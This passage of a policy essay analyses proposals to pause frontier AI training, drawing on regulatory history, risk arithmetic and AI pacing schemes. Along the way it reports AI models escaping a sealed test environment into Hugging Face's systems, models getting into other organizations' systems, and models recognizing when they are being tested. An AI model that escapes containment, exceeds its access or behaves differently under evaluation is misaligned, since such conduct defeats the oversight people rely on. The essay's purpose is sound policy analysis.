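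The risk also depends on how a pause ends. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies would need charters after the pause, so the new department could require them to increase the size of their models in steps. Biologists similarly agreed in 1974 to stop certain gene-splicing experiments and later resumed them under safety guidelines. A pause that ends suddenly, because a rival breaks it or a new government repeals it, leaves no time for a gradual increase. There has never been a long halt in AI development, so nobody has observed how developers behave after one.

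### Can safety research continue without new models?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early case against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She expected a pause to harm alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. She argued that earlier theorists, who had no capable models to test, had spread misleading ideas. During a pause, she argued, progress would stall again and similar ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them. Access to a feared technology can produce the evidence that corrects a mistaken fear, as it did with saccharin, whose continued sale gave researchers people to study.

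The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A pause on larger models would leave researchers with the current ones, which are much more capable than anything Belrose could study then. Researchers also still have plenty to explain about the current models. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Someone who believes him could reasonably want that plan before anyone builds larger models.

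Belrose's defenders could answer that the most important failures may appear only in more capable systems, so researchers with old models would solve the wrong problems. Past research could help settle this. If safety researchers can reproduce most recent discoveries on two-year-old models, a two-year pause would do little to slow their work. If many important discoveries needed the newest model, Belrose's objection still has force.

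A broadly interpreted pause could also stop some safety research. Such experiments can involve retraining a large model to see whether an unwanted behavior disappears, and the sponsors mention no exemption for this work in their summary.

### Lost medicines and weaker defences

Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But the bill sets its threshold by the number of operations used in training, whatever the model is for. The pause would therefore cover a general model that helps to design drugs if it were large enough, but not a small model built only to predict protein shapes.

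Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a different limit, which Marcus quotes with approval. Companies could keep developing narrow tools, as well as systems well below the best current models in programming, hacking and acting on their own. That would preserve many of the benefits of AI, though a more capable general model might make discoveries that the narrow tools would not.

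How much a pause would harm computer security depends on who obeys it. If everyone does, neither attackers nor defenders get stronger models, and defenders keep the ones that have already helped them find thousands of flaws. If only the United States stops, attackers abroad could gain better tools than American defenders have. The Washington Free Beacon reasonably objects to that outcome. Its claim that no sane leader would give up advanced security tools is harder to apply to a pause on training, which need not take away any tool already in use.

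### Who would enforce it?

Belrose also feared that only something close to a world government could enforce a lasting ban, and that such a government might become a permanent tyranny. The Sanders-Casar bill stops well short of that, but it would give one department the power to monitor models at every stage and supervise the destruction of banned ones. Marcus worries that its definitions would leave room for authoritarians to "play games with the rules". The June order on Anthropic's models, which named no specific concern, showed how much discretion officials can have even without a new law.

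Supporters of the bill have a similar worry about companies. Sanders objects to leaving the future of humanity to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and whoever built a superintelligence first might gain more power than any regulator. So power could become dangerously concentrated with or without a ban.

Enforcing a halt would probably become more intrusive the longer it lasted. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites in many countries without governing those countries. At first, inspectors could watch the largest data centers in a similar way, since only a few companies own them. But training methods keep improving. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, developers would need only 1/243 of the original amount after five years. The rule would then have to cover many more, smaller sites, and officials would need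 to watch far more people to enforce it.

### How likely must a pause be to hold?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent if careful developers stay in the lead, 8 percent if a pause fails and less careful developers take the lead, and 2 percent if everyone keeps the pause. The last figure includes any risk that remains after the pause ends.

Let q be the probability that the pause holds. The risk with a pause is then

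(2% × q) + (8% × (1 − q))

The risk with a pause is below 5 percent only if q is greater than 50 percent. If q is 60 percent, the pause lowers the risk to 4.4 percent. If q is 20 percent, it raises the risk to 6.8 percent.

How reliable the pause has to be depends on the three estimates. The break-even value of q is (failed pause − no pause) ÷ (failed pause − kept pause).

| Assumption | No pause | Pause fails | Pause holds | Pause helps if q is above |
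|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 8% | 2% | 50% |
| Other developers are almost as careful | 5% | 6% | 2% | 25% |
| Other developers are reckless | 5% | 15% | 2% | 77% |
| Leading developers are less careful than they seem | 7% | 8% | 2% | 17% |
| Safety research makes little progress during the pause | 5% | 8% | 4% | 75% |
| A later jump cancels the whole benefit | 5% | 8% | 5% | Never |
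| Safety rules lower the risk without a pause | 4% | 8% | 2% | 67% |
| Every risk is ten times smaller | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 50% |

As the last row shows, two people whose estimates of AI's danger differ by a factor of ten can reach the same verdict on a pause, because only the relative sizes of the three risks matter. So an estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction isn't enough to show that a pause would help. People would also need to know how much the risk changes if a pause holds or fails.

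The example assumes that a pause either holds or fails, but a real one could hold for years and then break down suddenly. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in that case is 12 percent. If a pause has a 60 percent chance of holding, a 20 percent chance of failing early and a 20 percent chance of breaking down late, the total risk is 1.2 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 5.2 percent. This is slightly higher than the risk with no pause, even though the pause would probably hold.

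Much of the disagreement between Marcus and the Future of Life Institute could be about q, the chance that a ban keeps the whole world from building superintelligence. That chance might be 20 percent for an American ban with no agreement abroad and 80 percent for a verified treaty between the main countries. With the starting figures, the ban would raise risk to 6.8 percent and the treaty would lower it to 3.2 percent. Both values of q are guesses, and the second assumes that the countries sign the treaty. Supporters of a unilateral pause can argue that it might raise q by making a treaty more likely, while opponents can argue that stopping first gives up something to bargain with.

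### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when a loss is total and irreversible, so a risk of extinction calls for a different method. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing to win it back. If an activity has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each decade, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 decades of it. Taleb and his colleagues limit the argument to harm that could spread through the whole system, so it doesn't apply to every danger that frightens people.

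When a pause would cause an ordinary loss, the size of the catastrophe it might prevent affects how much it must lower the risk to be justified. Suppose a pause delays medical progress and 30 million people die as a result. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the pause saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 267. If we also count 800 billion people who might live later, the threshold falls to about 1 in 27,000. If the loss from a catastrophe has no limit, any reduction is enough.

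The historical cases could be misleading here. Germany's nuclear phase-out would have been justified only if the chance of an accident were at least ten times the highest estimate. That margin disappears if the feared loss is thousands of times larger than the Fukushima accident. But this argument applies only to the most extreme dangers. Sanders has also compared the event he fears to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and losses on that scale are finite, so the ordinary comparison still applies to them.

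A much bigger problem is that a pause may also carry a risk of extinction. Even if the catastrophe in the invented example were human extinction, the pause would still need a better than even chance of holding, because a greater loss raises the expected harm in all three cases by the same factor. The argument from ruin is a reason to give up some medical progress for a lower chance of extinction, but it can't be used to determine which of two policies has the lower chance.

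A pause could also leave humanity more exposed to other disasters that advanced AI might prevent. If this added half a percentage point to the risk under a pause that holds, the break-even in the example would rise from 50 to about 55 percent. The break-even could instead fall if a pause prevented disasters that AI might cause, such as the one Sanders's office warns of, in which AI helps someone develop a biological weapon that kills tens of millions.

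In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Cass Sunstein accepts that governments should pay for a margin of safety against catastrophic harm, even when its probability is low or unknown. But he insists that they also examine the worst that the precaution itself could cause. Otherwise, the same reasoning could be used to demand both banning a technology and allowing it, since people can imagine either choice leading to extinction.

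But supporters of a pause don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. The data-center bill cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe people out. A pause that removed even a 10 percent risk would prevent 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, far more than the 30 million in the example. If the risk were one in a million, removing it would prevent 8,000. The argument from ruin therefore matters most to people who think the danger is small but count future generations heavily, and very small probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

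The economist Robin Hanson questions whether AI replacing people would be a loss like any other extinction. His *This time is always different* describes AIs as our descendants, and he expects them to differ from us and win conflicts with us. Most people probably wouldn't find this comforting, and the argument from ruin doesn't require them to agree on why extinction is bad.

Hanson also argues from history. Many past changes seemed to risk huge losses, he writes, so people need concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad before they block it. A commenter on his blog replied that the evidence of what is lost by blocking a change comes from regions that did so while the rest of the world went ahead, which showed what those regions were missing. A global pause would allow no such comparison. A similar gap weakens the historical record as evidence of safety, because nobody would have been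 left to record a change that ended humanity.

### Why reactors are a poor guide

Economists could estimate the harm from Germany's reactor closures because the substitute, coal power, had been in use for generations. Under an AI pause, the substitute would be a future model from another developer or a later model from the same one. These models don't exist yet, so nobody can measure how often they do harm.

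The target risk is also harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear power. The world has run hundreds of reactors for decades and had a few severe accidents, enough to give a rough rate. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that a pause is meant to prevent. Estimates such as Hinton's are expert judgments, and other experts with the same evidence give very different numbers.

Closing a reactor permanently removes the danger at that site, whatever other countries do with theirs. The benefit of an American pause would be less certain, because a superintelligence that escaped control in another country could harm Americans as much as one built in California. How much the pause reduced that risk would depend on other countries stopping too. A German minister in 2011 could have been confident that the closures would prevent accidents at those reactors, and needed to estimate only the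 harm from burning coal instead. An American official considering a pause would have to estimate both how much it would reduce the risk from AI and what other risks it would create.

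## Rules that reduce risk without an all-or-nothing ban

Officials who can't say how much a ban would help can choose rules that fall between a ban and doing nothing. Regulators have tried many such rules. Each can act at some stage to keep alarm from leading to a harmful ban, but each has failed somewhere.

| Tool | How it interrupts the path from alarm to harm |
|---|---|
| Duty to state substitute risks | Officials have to look at marginal measures before they choose a ban |
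| Exemptions | People without a good substitute keep what they need |
| Approval once safety is shown | A condition for allowing the product replaces the demand for zero risk |
| Thresholds that trigger safeguards | The government tightens by degrees instead of banning |
| Staged access | Careful users don't have to switch or go without |
| Expiry dates and scheduled review | A mistaken ban ends before much harm builds up |
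| Procedures agreed before a crisis | Officials choose the response before anyone is frightened |

### Looking at the substitute first

The EPA's second asbestos ban, unlike its first, took into account whether a safer alternative would be available when the ban took effect. Congress had required the agency to consider this, as far as practicable, when it rewrote the chemicals law in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies imported. Eight chlorine factories still used it in their equipment, and cities use chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The replacement equipment contains PFAS, long-lasting chemicals with health risks of their own. The EPA acknowledged this, kept the ban, and gave the factories at least five years to convert, with up to twelve for a company that had several to rebuild.

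An AI version could fit on one page. Before the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, an official could have listed who would lose access, what they would use instead, and which smaller steps the department had rejected. In an emergency, the law could let officials act first and publish the page within two weeks.

Opponents of a rule can use a duty to consider substitutes to stall it. The EPA took eight years to ban chrysotile under the new law, after its 1991 court defeat had discouraged it from trying for much longer than that. Courts could reduce the problem by checking that officials considered the substitute, without demanding a precise estimate of its risks. Nobody could give such an estimate for a pause on advanced AI, because the substitute is a model that doesn't exist yet.

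### Exemptions that end

The exemptions for DDT in malaria control and for CFCs in asthma inhalers protected people who had no good alternative. Exemptions worked less well for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that, like CFCs, destroys ozone. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but American strawberry growers kept winning exemptions for about another decade, which gave them less reason to look for a substitute.

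A pause on AI training could exempt safety research and computer defence, much as the Commerce Department let trusted US organizations return to Mythos 5 in June 2026. Officials could distinguish spraying DDT on a bedroom wall from spraying it on cotton, but AI uses are harder to distinguish because the same request can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or for someone who wants to exploit it. The exemption therefore has to depend on who the user is, and hackers can steal a trusted user's password. Safety research is even harder to exempt, because somebody has to train a larger model to learn whether it deceives its testers. A generous exemption would therefore allow the training that the pause forbids.

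### Approval once safety is shown

Drug makers must show that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious illnesses, based on an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour. The maker must then run further trials. Patients with HIV and cancer got some drugs years sooner this way. Some companies were slow to finish the trials, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA require a follow-up trial to be under way before approval.

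Anthony Aguirre's 2026 proposal would likewise require developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, but it would exempt narrow tools and weaker models.

There is no agreed way to show that a superintelligence wouldn't take control from people. A drug company can give a medicine to 3,000 volunteers and count the injuries, but an AI developer can't run a similar trial, because a failed trial would be the catastrophe. If Evan Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning such a system, the approval rule would act as a ban for now and carry the same countervailing risks as any other ban.

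### Asilomar: a moratorium that became a scale

In the 1970s, biologists found a way to end a moratorium on some of their research. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including ones that added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria, and scientists largely complied.

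About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets and filtered air. They also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, as a biological barrier. A researcher in Alabama soon bred a strain that died without chemicals only a laboratory would supply. The group still forbade a few experiments, such as those with the most dangerous germs.

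In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into rules with four levels of physical containment. Researchers then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, which they fed to mice or injected into them. The DNA hardly ever caused infection. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The FDA approved insulin from gene-spliced bacteria in 1982, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research.

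The rules bound only researchers with NIH money, and the Asilomar meeting left biological weapons off the agenda. The moratorium restrained only people who were willing to follow it. The Soviet Union was secretly building a huge biological weapons programme at the time and later used gene splicing in it.

AI companies have a rough equivalent of the containment levels. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the abilities that would be too dangerous without enough safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had such an ability.

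The biologists used weakened bacteria that stay weak outside the laboratory, so a mistake did little harm. AI developers lack that advantage and rely on sealed test environments, but the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had got out of one.

### Giving access in stages

Thalidomide did terrible harm as a general remedy for nausea, but strict controls allowed it to return for the patients who needed it most. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer, but only for patients who joined a restricted programme. Doctors and pharmacists had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception. In Brazil, where leprosy patients received the drug under looser control, more babies were born with the injuries it had caused before.

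Access rules can also keep out people they were meant to help. For decades, American patients could get clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, only if they had regular blood tests recorded in a national registry. The FDA dropped the registry in 2025, partly because the paperwork made it harder for patients to get treatment.

Anthropic's release of Mythos to selected defenders worked on the same principle. But staged access controls only what happens after release, so it would not have helped with the July escape, which happened during testing. It also lets a company or government decide who counts as trustworthy, and in June that decision depended on nationality.

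### Rules that expire

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American rules designed from the start to change as evidence came in, and found few. One of the better examples is air quality, where the law requires the EPA to review its main pollution limits every five years. When the agency first limited fine particles in 1997, industry questioned the studies behind the decision. An institute funded jointly by the EPA and car makers then reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results. The EPA lowered the yearly limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. It often missed its five-year deadlines, but the review gave the agency and industry a reason to pay for evidence.

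A temporary ban can become permanent, as the example of Switzerland shows. In 2005 its voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. The government funded a large research programme, which reported in 2012 that the crops posed no greater risk to health or the environment than conventional ones. Parliament has extended the moratorium each time it was due to end.

An expiry date therefore helps only if officials have to justify extending it. A pause on AI could end automatically unless officials named the safeguard that was still missing and explained why a marginal measure wouldn't be enough. That would reduce the harm from a mistaken pause. But developers would also know when to have their next training run ready, which would make a sudden jump at the end more likely unless officials lifted the pause in steps.

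### Deciding before the crisis

After the stock market crash of 1987, American exchanges agreed on automatic trading halts. Under the current rules, a fall of 7 percent in the main share index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time without anyone having to argue for it. Economists still disagree about whether halts calm investors or make them rush to sell before trading stops.

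A similar plan for AI would settle who can suspend a model, on what evidence, for how long, and what the company must do to restore it. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how Anthropic and the government worked out these terms in June 2026, when the models were already off. A 2025 article in Just Security recommends a central system for reporting AI incidents and response plans that government and industry agree on in advance.

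But officials can ignore a plan. In 2016 the White House wrote a detailed pandemic playbook, and the next administration largely set it aside when COVID-19 arrived. The market halts are harder to ignore because they trigger automatically. AI has no equivalent of the share index, so someone will have to judge whether an incident is serious enough to trigger a response.

### When tightening turns into a ban

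Marginal measures can also add up to a ban that nobody voted for. If officials keep adding requirements with no set stopping point, the product can become too expensive to sell. Many critics think this happened to nuclear power in the United States.

The Congressional Budget Office found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times as much on average as their owners first estimated. Regulators introduced new rules during construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished parts. The physicist Bernard Cohen, in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), calculated that rules added during the 1970s increased the steel used in a plant by 41 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Regulators also required plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics say this standard sets no lower limit on doses, because any money that nuclear power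 saved made a further reduction look reasonable.

Other evidence points to causes besides safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to items such as engineering and supervising workers, rather than hardware. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. High interest rates made slow projects more expensive, and demand for electricity grew less than utilities had expected. Costs rose much more slowly in France, which built many copies of a few designs. More recently, two reactors in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the estimate, after builders started work with unfinished designs.

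The two explanations overlap. A rule that forces a redesign halfway through also creates extra work for engineers and supervisors, which may appear in the accounts as poor management. Regulation probably explains a large part of the American increase, but nobody has cleanly separated its share.

In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that, before imposing new requirements on existing plants, it must normally show a substantial gain in safety that justified the cost. It also set a target for how small the risk to people living near a plant should be. These measures gave regulators a point at which to stop adding requirements, but they came too late for most of the plants under construction.

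In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider the radiation principle, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Faster decisions should make it easier to replace coal. But Trump dismissed one of the commissioners the next month, and if the public stops trusting the regulator, the next accident could damage the industry more than the delays did.

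AI rules should specify which safeguards are enough. If a rule requires "adequate" safeguards for each new model without defining "adequate", regulators can interpret it so strictly that no model passes or so loosely that every model does.

### Preventing the first disaster

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators shut off cooling water in confusion. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have not clearly linked any deaths to it. The clean-up cost about a billion dollars. The article in Just Security reports that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984, and that the accident was associated with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. It concludes that the best way for the United States to avoid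 crippling rules on AI is to prevent a similar disaster.

The accident can't explain the whole decline. American utilities had been cancelling orders for years because of rising costs, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Still, the reaction to an accident can also do harm. Suppose the invented product whose ban added 13 deaths a year also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a frightening accident that injures nobody but leads to a twenty-year ban. That ban would add 260 deaths, so the risk of an accident adds an expected 2.6 deaths a year. A safety rule that halved this risk would save an expected 1.3 lives a year.

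People who want fewer rules and people who fear AI can therefore agree on some safeguards for different reasons. But a company that fears a public backlash also has a reason to hide its near misses, and a reporting system that would help prevent a disaster will produce frightening headlines in the meantime.

Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect plants and grade them. The grades affect insurance premiums, and chief executives see one another's results. American reactors went from producing less than 60 percent of their possible output around 1980 to about 90 percent in the 2000s, which suggests they were better run. The industry policed itself, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could still close a plant that ignored the inspectors.

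### Rules now in force for AI

The European Union's AI Act combines a short list of bans with duties that increase with risk. Since February 2025 it has prohibited eight practices, including social scoring, manipulative systems that cause serious harm, and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Some bans have exemptions. For example, employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

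The Act instead places duties on the makers of the most capable general models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The maker must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In the United States, the Sanders-Casar bill would use the same threshold to decide which training must stop.

Washington has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

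- internal controls on a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board that hears from all of them

The accord came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had got into other organizations' systems. It responded to the alarm with marginal measures, as the fear theory would recommend, but it creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

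In December, the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies will set standards for their controls and hold board reviews in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The arrangement resembles the one the nuclear utilities made in 1979, but no regulator backs the AI accord. The accord doesn't require a company to stop anything if an auditor finds that its controls don't work.

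### Limits that move

OpenAI has proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on November 30 that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the plan is meant to pace development, not end it.

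The proposed measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in small pieces called tokens and guess each token from the ones before it. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is about 0.69 in this case. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction drives most progress in AI. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when this logarithm falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at a common limit until they have, for example, a better way to monitor models' reasoning.

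This has advantages over an abstract promise because developers already measure the number and the limit applies before the danger arises. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, but if companies can loosen a limit based on their own evidence, somebody else needs to judge that evidence.

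In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but criticized the use of perplexity as the measure. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on December 4 and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan thinks perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

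A cap on one kind of training would move effort to reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems and which the cap doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning is the substitute here, like the products that replaced DDT and asbestos.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list similar faults but still support the proposal. They accept that a cap could end in a sudden jump, but think the delay is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time. Suppose a cap holds for twelve months and a company then makes up the lost ground in three. Researchers get an extra year to study current models, but much less time with each of the models that follow. Whether that is better overall depends on how much they can learn from the current models. To keep the jump small, Larsen and colleagues would prefer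 to also restrict the search for better training methods.

### Can anyone measure the thresholds?

Comparisons of perplexity between companies can mislead when their models split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of 1 in 16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, so its perplexity is 4. They predict equally well, but the second looks far more advanced. Measuring per word or per character would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test.

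Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, so it would count as a hopeless model and pass any limit based on perplexity. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one without reading the company's data and training code.

An annual review could also come long after a model has crossed Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Crossing the window would take about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

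A threshold therefore has to come early enough to leave time for the safeguard. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks a model can finish half the time, measured in the hours they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If models became dangerous at 100 hours, an invented figure, and the safeguard took four months to build, work on it would have to start when models reached about 46 hours. If the doubling time were two months, work would have to start at 25 hours.

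The same METR report warns that abilities are getting harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had already warned that evaluations were not on track to fill the role that such if-then commitments give them. Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Pachocki expects them to get better at this as perplexity falls, which would make the tests least reliable near the threshold, where they matter most.

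Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking other measures, including how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are closer to what people fear, but outsiders need access to check them. After assessing Anthropic in October 2026, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Speeding up other developers is a countervailing risk of transparency, which a government inspector with a duty of secrecy might reduce.

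### When a bright line is still better

To enforce a threshold, regulators need a way to measure what it limits, a trustworthy tester and time to respond. A flat ban can be better where they lack these and people would lose little from it. Social scoring, which is on Europe's list of banned AI uses, is a good candidate because hardly anyone depends on it. Banning AI translation would make much less sense because many people rely on it.

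The line between what is banned and what is allowed also has to be clear. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, but still allowed range-finders and other military lasers. The ban has largely held, probably because a weapon built to blind is easy to describe and armies have other ways to fight. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons drew an equally clear line but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it for almost twenty years.

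Some AI uses fit the first pattern. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A country gives up little by accepting this, although checking another country's command system would be hard.

Kaplan wants companies to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, and many people would like to make this a bright line too. But the share of research that AI performs can rise gradually from 10 to 90 percent, with no obvious place to stop. A ban would be easier to enforce if it applied to a step an inspector can see, such as starting a large training run that no named person has approved.
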